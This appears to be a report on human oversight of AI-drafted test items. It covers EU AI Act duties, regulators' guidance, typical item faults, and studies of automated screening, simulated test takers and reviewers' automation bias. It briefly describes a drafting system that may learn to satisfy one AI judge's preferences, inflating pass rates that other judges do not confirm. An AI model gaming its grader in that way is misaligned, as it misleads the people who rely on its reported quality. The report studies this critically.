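According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the duty extends to general chatbots and to contractors. It therefore covers a freelance item writer who drafts with a chatbot for a testing organisation. It less clearly covers a freelance expert who only reads the drafts, though it would be odd to train the people who produce drafts and not those who are supposed to catch the errors. The regulator does not require certificates, a standard course or an AI officer. It recommends keeping a record of the training, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

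Article 4 is less demanding than Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the training necessary for their task. A one-hour introduction to chatbots might satisfy Article 4 but leave a reviewer unprepared to judge an AI-generated pharmacology item.

### The Spanish guide and the European standard

AESIA published its non-binding guide on 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus. Its worked examples are an insulin pump and a system that proposes social benefits, so a test maker has to adapt the guide.

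The guide distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person validates each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts first and a person can reverse the result afterwards. AESIA generally recommends the first for high-risk systems, but acknowledges that the volume of outputs often makes it impossible. Prior approval suits fixed exams, where expert approval of every item was normal long before AI. It cannot work for a product that writes a new question for each student during the test, because the question appears a second after the model writes it. AESIA also advises against relying on later correction where the harm is hard to undo.

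The guide's most practical proposal is a "forced error" mode, a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds it, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether people notice the errors. It works only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause harm. General chatbots don't have such a mode, but a test maker can imitate it by changing the key in a few sound items and mixing them into a training set kept separate from the live item bank. This goes further than Article 14(4)(b) because it tests whether reviewers resist a wrong answer, not only whether they know about automation bias.

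The European standard on human oversight is still in preparation. Both AESIA and VDE expected it in prEN 18229-1, a draft that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, covers only logging. They have moved human oversight to a separate part, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the German edition of that part, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), as a draft on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October.

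DIN's published table of contents lists three categories of oversight: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Item review seems closest to the first, which would help with the awkward phrase about the period of use. The draft also has headings on overload, on testing for automation bias, and on separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from BSI, the British standards body, the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. It will therefore affect a testing organisation that only deploys a tool mostly through the provider's instructions.

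According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can choose to use harmonised standards to help demonstrate compliance. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided on an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next version, so a testing body that objected to the oversight draft this autumn might not have its objection addressed until after the first edition is in use.

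### The 2014 Standards on reviewers and experts

The profession's main text, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, is older than generative AI, but it applies to an item whether a person or a model drafted it. The current edition dates from 2014, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. In a checklist for credentialing tests, based on that edition, Cizek notes that the procedures used to develop a test usually provide the most extensive evidence of its quality.

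Standard 4.8 calls for item review through statistical analysis, expert judges or both. An organisation that uses experts should document their qualifications, relevant experience and demographic characteristics, as well as the instructions and training they received for the review. This overlaps with the AI Act on competence and training. Article 26(2) has no counterpart to the demographic element, which serves fairness because people with similar backgrounds may all miss the same cultural assumption. Standard 4.8 does not mention authority, so an organisation could choose and train its experts well, document this and still ignore their advice without departing from the standard.

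The Standards also don't specify how to settle disagreements between experts. Beck (2020) reviewed the use of expert judgement in test development and found that there is almost never a criterion for deciding between experts who contradict one another. Experts can also end up speculating unreliably when they judge whether test takers will understand an item or find a distractor plausible. Beck wants explicit guidelines, above all in the Standards. AI drafting makes the problem harder because an organisation may have many more items to judge, and a draft can stay in by default if a dispute is never resolved. Requiring reviewers to agree on the key before an item enters the exam would prevent that.

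A new edition of the Standards is being prepared. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025), members who responded recommended adding AI, machine learning and automation. At a joint session in 2026, AERA and NCME, two of the three sponsoring associations, invited comments on the revision, including its chapters on credentialing and educational testing.

### Exam regulators and testing bodies

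In England, awarding organisations, which set and award qualifications, must follow the General Conditions of Recognition set by the exam regulator, Ofqual. In its policy paper on AI, Ofqual (2024) adopted a precautionary principle for the most critical processes, including the design and development of qualifications. Its clearest rule is that using AI as the sole marker breaches the conditions, partly because they require human judgement. Ofqual (2026) repeated this in a January working paper on marking.

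The 2024 paper presents support for the design and development of assessments as an opportunity. It gives awarding organisations in England no AI-specific rule on reviewing AI-drafted questions comparable to the one on marking, though the general requirements of validity and fairness still apply to those questions. Ofqual replaced the paper on 16 July 2026 with a version that puts more emphasis on innovation and growth. Ofqual said in a notice on BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* page that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

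Professional bodies have so far offered principles more than procedures. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association reports that organisations already use AI to develop questions and calls human oversight fundamental, but it doesn't say what qualifications a reviewer should have or who may stop an item. The description of *Human oversight in AI* (2025), a session at a testing conference, lists overseers' competence, their vigilance in repetitive work and their trust in convincing output as problems the field still has to address.

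### Which rules bind

| Rule | Legal force | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses | Providers |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses | Deployers |
| General Conditions of Recognition | Binding now | Awarding organisations that Ofqual regulates |
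| AESIA's guide | Voluntary | Nobody |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft, and voluntary once adopted | Nobody |
| 2014 Standards | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |

The AI Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use their AI system's output in the EU. An American company that uses AI in New Jersey to draft items for an admission test in Paris may therefore have to comply, but a state bar exam that candidates take only in the United States is outside the Act.

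A contract can make voluntary standards binding. A licensing authority that buys its questions from a company can require the company to follow the 2014 Standards, name its reviewers and withdraw any item on request. For an exam outside both the AI Act and Ofqual's rules, such a clause may create the only enforceable oversight duty that refers to the items themselves.

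## What goes wrong in machine-drafted items and which checks find it

In their white paper, Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner list risks that test developers should know about, including invented facts, outdated knowledge, bias, weak command of smaller languages, copied text and overreliance. An item reviewer also needs to know what each fault looks like in a draft, how often the model in use produces it in the subject being tested, and which check is likely to find it. Expert reading, automated screening and field tests each miss faults that another check would catch.

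### Seven faults and how to find them

Automated screening means any software check of a draft item before people answer it, from text matching to a second language model that tries to solve the item.

**A wrong key.** In a nursing item, candidates must work out how many 250 mg tablets make up a 0.5 g dose, choosing from 1, 2, 3 and 4. The answer is 2, but the model has keyed 4. An expert will probably find the error by working out the answer before looking at the key. A second model can also solve the item, but it may make the same mistake. In a field test, the item's discrimination will usually be negative.

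**Some items have two defensible answers.** For example, the key to an item on the main drawback of a variable-rate loan for the borrower might be "monthly payments may rise", when "the total cost is uncertain" is also reasonable. A reviewer who agrees with the key can easily overlook the second answer, so expert review works best when the reviewer has to argue for each of the other options. It is also a useful warning if a second model picks the other answer. In a field test, strong candidates split between the two options, which lowers the item's discrimination without necessarily making it negative.

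**Implausible wrong options** let people find the answer by elimination. For example, an item might ask which treaty founded the European Economic Community and offer the Treaty of Rome, the Kyoto Protocol, the Treaty of Waitangi and the Treaty of Tordesillas. Someone who knows very little European history can still eliminate the last three. Experts will notice an extreme case, but Beck's review found their judgement of plausibility unreliable. Software may predict that the item is too easy. A field test is the best check because it counts how many people choose each option.

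A machine-drafted item can depend on a false fact. For example, a passage for ten-year-olds might describe Kilimanjaro as the highest mountain in Kenya, and an item might ask which country the mountain is in. The key, Kenya, follows from the passage, but Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania. A field test will probably miss the error because good readers will choose Kenya and the item will appear to work well. An expert will find it only by knowing the fact or looking it up. Spelling and style checks won't detect it, but software that compares each claim with a reliable source can help.

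A machine-drafted item can test the wrong skill. For example, the blueprint might specify an item on drawing inferences, but the passage contains the sentence "Lena took an umbrella because the sky was grey" and the question is why Lena took an umbrella. Pupils only have to find the sentence, not infer anything. The item may still separate good readers from weak ones, so its statistics can look fine. The best check is for an expert to compare the item with the blueprint, and a model can do a first pass.

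Machine-drafted items can contain cultural or linguistic bias. Suppose a mathematics item asks how many runs per ball a cricket team needs to score 36 runs in four overs. The answer is 1.5, but only people who know that an over has six balls can work it out. Reviewers who grew up with cricket may not notice the problem, and automated screening is weak at finding it. An analysis of differential item functioning can find it if the field test includes enough people from each group and the organisation knows each person's group. Language can also cause bias. Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner point out that the standard German of Luxembourg, Austria and Switzerland differs from that of Germany, so a model can write correct German that does not suit the pupils.

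**Closeness to a protected or published text.** A machine-drafted item can closely match a published one. For example, a law item might describe a courier who slips on spilled oil outside a bakery, while a commercial preparation book has the same case with a postman and a café, and the same four options in the same order. The draft may infringe copyright, and candidates who bought the book would have an advantage. Few experts would recognise the source. Text-matching software finds near copies if the book is among the texts it searches, but it often misses paraphrases. A field test may not reveal the problem, because the item may just look easy.

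An organisation can also copy its own secure items to the model by using them as examples in a prompt. Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, avoided this by writing new example passages and questions instead of using their confidential item bank.

### What happened when students and experts tried the items

One of the largest field studies is *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). The study used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, to write ten-question multiple-choice exams for American college courses from each course's own materials. The model also evaluated its own questions, removed those whose answer keys did not match its second assessment, and kept the ten it rated hardest. In spring 2025, 1,208 students in 71 classes took these exams. Another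 478 students in 20 statistics classes answered questions that human experts had written for a 2012 practice exam in Advanced Placement Statistics, a college-level course for high-school students.

Students answered about 60% of the AI questions correctly, against 39% of the human ones. To estimate discrimination, Isley and colleagues used a standard model in which a student's chance of a correct answer is

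1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, the slope that sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. In simple item analysis, discrimination is instead a correlation. The AI questions had an average a of 1.3, and the human ones 1.2. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.25, so the two sets may well have been equally discriminating.

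This is encouraging evidence about average quality but much weaker evidence about individual faulty items. The researchers did not randomly assign classes to the two kinds of exam, and the AI exams covered many subjects while the human questions covered only statistics. Classes averaged about 17 students, so few people answered any one AI question. The analysis also assumed that a is always positive. A wrong key tends to produce a negative a, but here a miskeyed question could only have appeared as hard or weakly discriminating.

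In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o write 22 multiple-choice questions for a university course on language processing. Three experts checked the questions and left them unchanged, and 45 students then took the test. The experts' ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 and the students' 3.8. On five of the questions, every student gave the same answer, so those questions could not distinguish stronger students from weaker ones.

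For the other 17, Wróblewska and colleagues report a mean discrimination of 0.75 and conclude that the items can match human-written ones. In their results table, however, ten of the 17 values are negative and the mean is about −0.13. They describe a negative value as a red flag for mis-scoring, but these values don't show that ten questions had wrong keys. The analysis estimated a single trait from the students' answers and their star ratings of the questions together, so "ability" may partly reflect how generously a student rated the test. Forty-five students are also too few for stable estimates. The study therefore doesn't establish either good discrimination or widespread miskeying. It does show that experts approved a test whose published statistics should have prompted another review of more than half of the usable items.

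Its check for differential item functioning would not have revealed cultural or linguistic bias either, because it compared stronger students with weaker ones rather than, for example, native speakers with non-native ones.

Ma and colleagues looked at whether items test the intended skill. They asked GPT-4o to write questions on ten informational passages, with each question requiring one of three types of inference, such as connecting two sentences by working out what a pronoun refers to. Three experts judged 93.8% of the 357 resulting items to be of good general quality, but found that only 42.6% required the type of inference requested. With the prompt that worked best for this, 46.1% did, and about a third of the items asked for facts stated in the passage.

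One rejected item was a question about where people can buy doughnuts. The keyed answer was "at a doughnut shop", but the options also included a coffee shop and a restaurant. A reader who relied on general knowledge could defend all three.

The experts also found the wrong-skill fault harder to judge. Before they reconsidered their disagreements, pairs of raters agreed on general quality for 87–90% of items but on inference type for only 69–70%. A review form with a single "acceptable" box would therefore hide this fault, which was the model's most common. No students answered these items, so the 93.8% is a rate of expert approval.

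None of these studies involved an exam that decided admission or a licence, as the California bar exam of February 2025 did.

### Why approval of a passage is weak evidence

The quality of a reading passage's writing cannot show how well the items based on it measure reading, because only the items produce scores. For example, in a Luxembourg experiment with passages for fifth-grade pupils, Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner (2025) showed 89 reviewers six German passages, two by a human test developer and four by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Thirty-four of the reviewers had experience in teaching or test development. All six passages averaged more than 4 out of 5 for quality, and no more than half the reviewers correctly identified the author of any one passage.

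The best-rated passage was a GPT-4 text about earthworms. Only 31% of reviewers recognised it as machine-written, while 44% attributed it to a human. Experienced reviewers' answers did not differ significantly from the others'. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a similar result for questions. In a 2025 experiment by Cardia and colleagues, seven university instructors did little better than chance at telling machine-generated questions from human-written ones.

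None of this shows that the passages would work in a test. An expert had chosen the four GPT-4 texts from a larger set of drafts, so reviewers saw some of the better ones. The ratings were also so high that it was hard to tell a good passage from an excellent one. Above all, no pupils read the passages or answered questions about them.

Suppose a class answers questions about a passage on earthworms, and most of the pupils who do well learned about earthworms the month before. The scores would reflect that biology lesson more than reading skill, even if the passage was clear and engaging. One way to check for this is to give the questions without the passage to a comparable group. If that group does nearly as well, pupils can answer the questions without reading the passage. A field test with the passage can then show whether the questions separate stronger readers from weaker ones.

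More recently, Peters, Drackert and Horbach (2026), in *KI in der Testentwicklung*, compared GPT-generated passages with ones by trained writers for a test of German as a foreign language. They found that the generated texts were a valuable starting point but still needed adjusting.

### How much automated screening catches

The August 2026 study by Maeda and Lu is the most direct test of whether software can predict which items a testing programme will reject. They trained language models on their 52,759 school test items, 34% of them rejected, using each item's text and a short critique written by another model. On items it had not seen, the best version had an AUC of .80, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen rejected item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one 80% of the time.

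At the standard cut-off, the model flagged 64% of rejected items (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 81% of accepted ones (its specificity). Maeda and Lu suggest a lower cut-off for AI-generated drafts, because new drafts are cheap. The effect is easier to see with an invented batch of 1,000 drafts, of which 340 deserve rejection:

| Cut-off | Bad drafts flagged | Bad drafts missed | Good drafts flagged |
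|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 218 | 122 | 125 |
| .25 | 306 | 34 | 383 |

With the lower cut-off, the organisation would discard or recheck 689 of the 1,000 drafts, and 34 bad ones would still get through. If it used the standard setting and reviewed only flagged drafts, more than a third of the bad ones would reach candidates without review. The screen is therefore more useful for discarding drafts before expert review than for deciding which drafts can skip it.

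It flagged only 27% of the items that the programme had rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. It also did much better on mathematics (AUC .86) than on English (.72). Maeda and Lu left passages, images and answer keys out of the input, so the model could not compare a key with the correct answer or notice a false statement in a passage. The model that wrote the critiques was very small, and a stronger one might do better. The study also did not separately test AI-generated drafts, whose faults may differ from those in an existing item bank.

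Newer models have produced much higher pass rates, but other AI models did the judging. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) describes a closed-loop system for English school tests. A model drafts an item and then critiques its own draft as a hostile reviewer. A commercial AI judge scores the result, and the system uses the judge's comments in later prompts. In the main run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 items, and the judge passed 97.8% of them.

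The researchers then had three models from other companies judge a sample of 390 items without seeing the first verdicts. Their agreement with the original judge was weak, with a kappa of about 0.13 after adjustment for how rare failures were in the main run. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three new judges agreed no better with one another. A system that learns from one judge's comments may also learn that judge's preferences, so the 97.8% pass rate applies only to that judge. No students answered the items, and no human experts rated them.

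Answer keys for fill-in questions were the clearest weakness. The key has to list every acceptable answer, and a candidate who writes a valid but unlisted synonym loses the mark. Of 100 sampled fill-in items, the original judge accepted 96, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 accepted 87, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about two-thirds. All the judges accepted at least 96% of multiple-choice items. When the researchers added rules against listing too many answers, the model tended to leave out valid ones.

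Pass rates also depended on the drafting model. Under the same rules and judge, 96.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's fill-in items for the final school year passed, compared with 82.8% of GPT-5.4's. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a fault rate measured on one model applies to another, even one released around the same time.

### Simulated test takers

If models could imitate a range of candidates, an organisation could try out its items without showing them to real people. In an early attempt, *Generating and Evaluating Tests for K-12 Students with Language Model Simulations*, Zelikman, Ma and colleagues (2023) selected GPT-generated sentences for a reading test using a model that predicts pupils' answers. Human experts then filtered the selection, partly because the researchers were concerned about automation bias, and 234 pupils took part in the trial. According to Isley and colleagues,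 the resulting tests had statistical properties similar to those of expert-made ones.

Recent results are less promising for discrimination, the statistic that exposes many wrong keys. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 793 Cambridge English reading items with known results from real learners. When the models predicted each item's discrimination directly, the typical rank correlation with the real values within a given proficiency level was close to zero, and the best was .172. Having the models answer the items and treating them as a class of students raised the correlation to .231, still far too low to replace a field test. Asking a model to act as a weak, average or strong learner did not reliably produce the expected differences in ability.

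Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found a related gap at the lower end of the rating scale. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, to simulate 1,300 people whose age, education, region and sex matched the Korean population. The simulated people rated their digital skills on 14 items, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of 6,245 real adults. The real adults chose the lowest rating in 14–21% of their answers, while the simulated people chose it in 0.2–0.3%. Among real adults aged 60 and over with only primary education, 86% gave themselves the lowest rating on every computer item, but none of their simulated counterparts did.

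The simulated answers were highly consistent with one another, so a common measure of reliability did not reveal the problem. The study used a self-rating questionnaire, not a scored test, so the result does not apply directly to exams. But an exam developer who relied on a simulated sample without weak candidates could easily conclude that an item was too easy, or miss a fault that affects only weak candidates.

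Models are more useful for narrower tasks. If several strong models independently choose the same option instead of the key, an expert should check the item. Models can also help sort drafts by likely difficulty. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which used questions from Brazil's national exam, the ENEM, found that models ranked items usefully but made systematic errors about how hard they were. It recommends using models as a first screen, followed by human review and a small trial with real test takers.

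### What five wrong keys do to a candidate

Suppose a licensing exam has 100 four-option items and a pass mark of 70. A candidate has a 72% chance of knowing the right answer to each item, so the expected score is 72. Five of the items are miskeyed.

1. On the 95 sound items, the candidate can expect 95 × 0.72 = 68.4 marks.
2. On a miskeyed item, the candidate gets the mark only by choosing the particular wrong option that the key credits. The candidate chooses a wrong option 28% of the time. If those errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the chance of a mark is 0.28 ÷ 3, or about 0.093.
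3. The five miskeyed items therefore add about 5 × 0.093 = 0.47 marks.
4. The new expected score is 68.4 + 0.47, or about 68.9.

The candidate's expected score has fallen by about 3.1 marks, to just below the pass mark. Actual scores vary around the expected one, and if answers to different items are independent, the candidate's chance of passing drops from a little over 70% to about 45%.

The statistical review before results go out can often find these items by their negative discrimination. An expert then has to confirm the right answer, because a tricky but correct item can produce a similar pattern. The organisation has several ways to repair the scores, and they affect this candidate differently:

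| Repair | Expected score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the five keys and rescore | 72 out of 100 | 70 |
| Remove the items and lower the pass mark in proportion | 68.4 out of 95 | 66.5 |
| Remove the items and keep the pass mark | 68.4 out of 95 | 70 |
| Give everyone the five marks | 73.4 out of 100 | 70 |

Correcting the keys is the best repair when each item has one right answer. If an item has two defensible answers, the organisation can credit both. If neither repair is possible, it can remove the item, but it must then adjust the pass mark, or this candidate ends up slightly worse off than with the wrong keys. Giving everyone the marks is simple, but it also raises a candidate's expected score from 69 to about 70.6, just above the pass mark.

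## Why reviewers miss faults and how review can be arranged

Correcting scores after an exam is difficult, so most of the protection has to come from the people who review the drafts beforehand. They miss faults for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. For example, reviewers who don't know the current law need a specialist's help, while those who know it but trust the model's answer key over their own knowledge need a different review procedure.

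### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output without enough checking and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to discount information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that result. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, for instance by approving a wrong key. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, for instance by not looking for a second correct answer in an item that the screening software passed.

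The machine's output has to cause the mistake. If a reviewer would have missed the same fault in a colleague's draft, the cause lies elsewhere. Suppose a nursing item gives 6 g as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, when the usual limit is 4 g. Reviewers could approve it for quite different reasons:

| Cause | What happens | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The reviewer believes the limit is 6 g | A reviewer who knows the subject better |
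| Fatigue | The reviewer knows the limit but skims the ninetieth item of the day | Shorter sessions |
| Fluent prose | The explanation reads like a textbook, so the reviewer assumes a competent author | Looking up the source |
| Automation bias | The reviewer remembers 4 g but assumes the model has seen newer guidance | Answering before seeing the key |

Reviewers would give fluent prose the same credit whether a person or a machine wrote it, while automation bias depends on what they believe about the machine. In practice the two causes combine. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental strain, and a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluency increases automation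 bias but found no study that tested this directly. A study could do so by giving two groups the same faulty drafts, some polished and some clumsy, and telling only one group that a machine wrote them.

### Noticing a fault and acting on it

A reviewer can miss a fault, or see it but still let the item through. Candidates get a faulty item in both cases, but better training in spotting errors helps only in the first.

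Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured the two separately in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with scores and reasons from an AI judge. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale, and analysed 26 of these errors. They told the raters to "verify, don't copy" but did not mention the planted errors. The raters recorded how far they agreed with each AI score and could then revise their own.

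The experts' agreement ratings distinguished planted errors from sound scores fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77. But the experts caught only 44% of the planted errors, and often didn't revise their own score after noticing one. Failing to revise isn't always deference, because an expert whose first score was sound had no reason to change it. That reason doesn't apply to item reviewers, because a fault they notice and leave alone stays in the item.

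The effort of objecting also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and built in errors. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the other half did, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Some may have noticed a problem and accepted the figure to avoid the extra work, though the experiment can't show what they noticed.

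Many review forms make it easier to approve an item than to reject it, because approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason and a proposed revision. An organisation can let reviewers reject an item with a few words and have someone else revise it. It can also ask more of reviewers who approve an item, for example by having them cite the source page that supports the key.

### What experiments on experts have found

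The largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience reduced the effect, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

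*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups were offered sound advice, so the effect on the other three was probably larger.

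Reviewers also miss some kinds of error more often than others. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definition of an emission. A wrong answer key that depends on a legal exception resembles this last kind of error more than a typing mistake.

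Other studies found weaker effects or none. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies showed automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used online workers or gave experts an unfamiliar task. Where experts did something close to their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where physicians' notes were almost indistinguishable whether or not the chatbot had helped with the consultation. This suggests the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, though the researchers did not plant errors for them to catch.

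### How far the results apply to test items

The medical trials resemble some parts of item review fairly closely. A diagnostic case looks much like a clinical exam item, and the physician, like the reviewer, has to decide whether a machine's proposed answer is right. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, more than many item reviewers get.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect among item reviewers. Checking items is their own job, and with no patient waiting, they can look up a source or leave a doubtful item for the next day. But they may not learn of a mistake until the field test, if at all, whereas a physician may learn within days that a diagnosis was wrong. The medical figures therefore show that qualified people can defer to wrong advice, but they can't be used as a catch rate for exam items.

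Evidence from law is limited. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter points out that judges have long training in deciding cases, but that there is little research on how to improve their judgement of AI advice. In coding, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that audit software with a scanning tool rely on it too much. Its results apply more directly to automated screening than to human reviewers.

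Studies that used actual test items mostly asked experts how good the items were. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, faculty members reviewed 260 AI-written items. They kept 41.5% unchanged, edited 33.1% and discarded 25.4%. These figures show that reviewers reject a lot of machine-written material, but not how many faults remained in the items they kept, because nobody knew beforehand how many there were.

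### Why warnings, training and explanations often disappoint

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The training may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The experts in *EduPanel* received an equally direct warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, although it was small and few could expect to win it.

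According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check the key in a minute if given a link to the exact paragraph of a statute, but would have more to read and still have to find the statute if given three paragraphs of the model's legal reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

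Teaching people where a model tends to fail has produced mixed results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) re-examines an earlier experiment in which such teaching improved people's work with an image recognition model but not with a language model answering questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. A person may recognise that the model is unreliable on a question and still not know the answer, so the accuracy of the final answer does not show what they learned. With a different measure, the teaching did appear to work. An item reviewer who doubts an answer key but cannot work out the right answer therefore needs someone to pass the item to.

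Warnings about particular cases look more promising than general ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on three other models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A test maker could show reviewers a similar light for each key, but if all the models share an error, a green light may discourage the reviewer from checking.

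### Ways to arrange the review

In one arrangement, the reviewer answers each question before seeing the key or its explanation. The system shows only the stem and options, and the reviewer chooses an answer, gives a reason, and notes any other defensible option. The system then reveals the key and blocks approval until someone resolves any disagreement. It should also save the reviewer's first answer, so that there is a record if the reviewer gives it up in favor of the model's.

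This arrangement has the best evidence. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the "cognitive forcing" measures, which make people think before they can accept advice, and reports that they reduce over-reliance. That research concerns AI-assisted decisions in general, so the size of the benefit for test items is unknown. The method works well for wrong keys and double answers but does little for a false statement in a passage or an item that tests the wrong skill, because the reviewer may choose the keyed answer without noticing either fault.

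It is feasible to hide from reviewers whether a machine wrote an item, because experts are poor at guessing. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues (2026) gave 27 nurse educators 25 items from ChatGPT and 25 from human educators, all in the same format. The educators identified the author correctly 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance. But in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 in the development of family medicine residency examinations*, raters suspected newly generated GPT-4 items slightly more than items by human experts.

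Reviewers who don't know a draft's source can still be strict. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generated mathematics items for the final school year in Vietnam. The system's automatic checks accepted drafts for 47 of 50 requirements in each run. Teachers who reviewed the drafts blind accepted at most 56.8% as ready to use, and found problems with formatting, invalid statements and incomplete solutions. The study did not compare these teachers with others who knew the source, so it doesn't show whether blinding made them stricter.

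Blinding also has drawbacks. Reviewers who don't know that a model wrote an item can't look for that model's typical faults, such as invented citations. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, but such people would have no reason for extra suspicion if they didn't know the source. Blinding also fits poorly with Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, under which overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. A reasonable compromise is to mix human and machine drafts in one queue, tell reviewers that any item may come from a model, apply the same checks to all items, and reveal the source after the first verdict.

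In the pathology study, reviewers discarded 41.7% of the items on clinical microbiology but kept 60% of those on molecular pathology unchanged, so an organisation that divides review time equally between subjects would spend too little on the weak ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often. Together with the mammogram results, this is good evidence for matching reviewers to topics, though even specialists need safeguards against being swayed by the model's suggestion.

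No study here establishes a safe limit on how many items a reviewer should check per hour. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, but after they controlled for other factors, people who took longer caught more errors and also raised more false alarms. They also cite earlier work in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had little time to decide. A limit is probably most useful for preventing deadlines that make checking impossible.

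An organisation can estimate the reviewing time in advance. At ten minutes per item, 1,000 drafts take one reviewer about 167 hours. If the reviewer reads for four hours a day, that is about 42 working days. Having a second reviewer read every draft as well doubles the total hours. If the schedule allows only two weeks, the organisation has to generate fewer drafts or find more reviewers.

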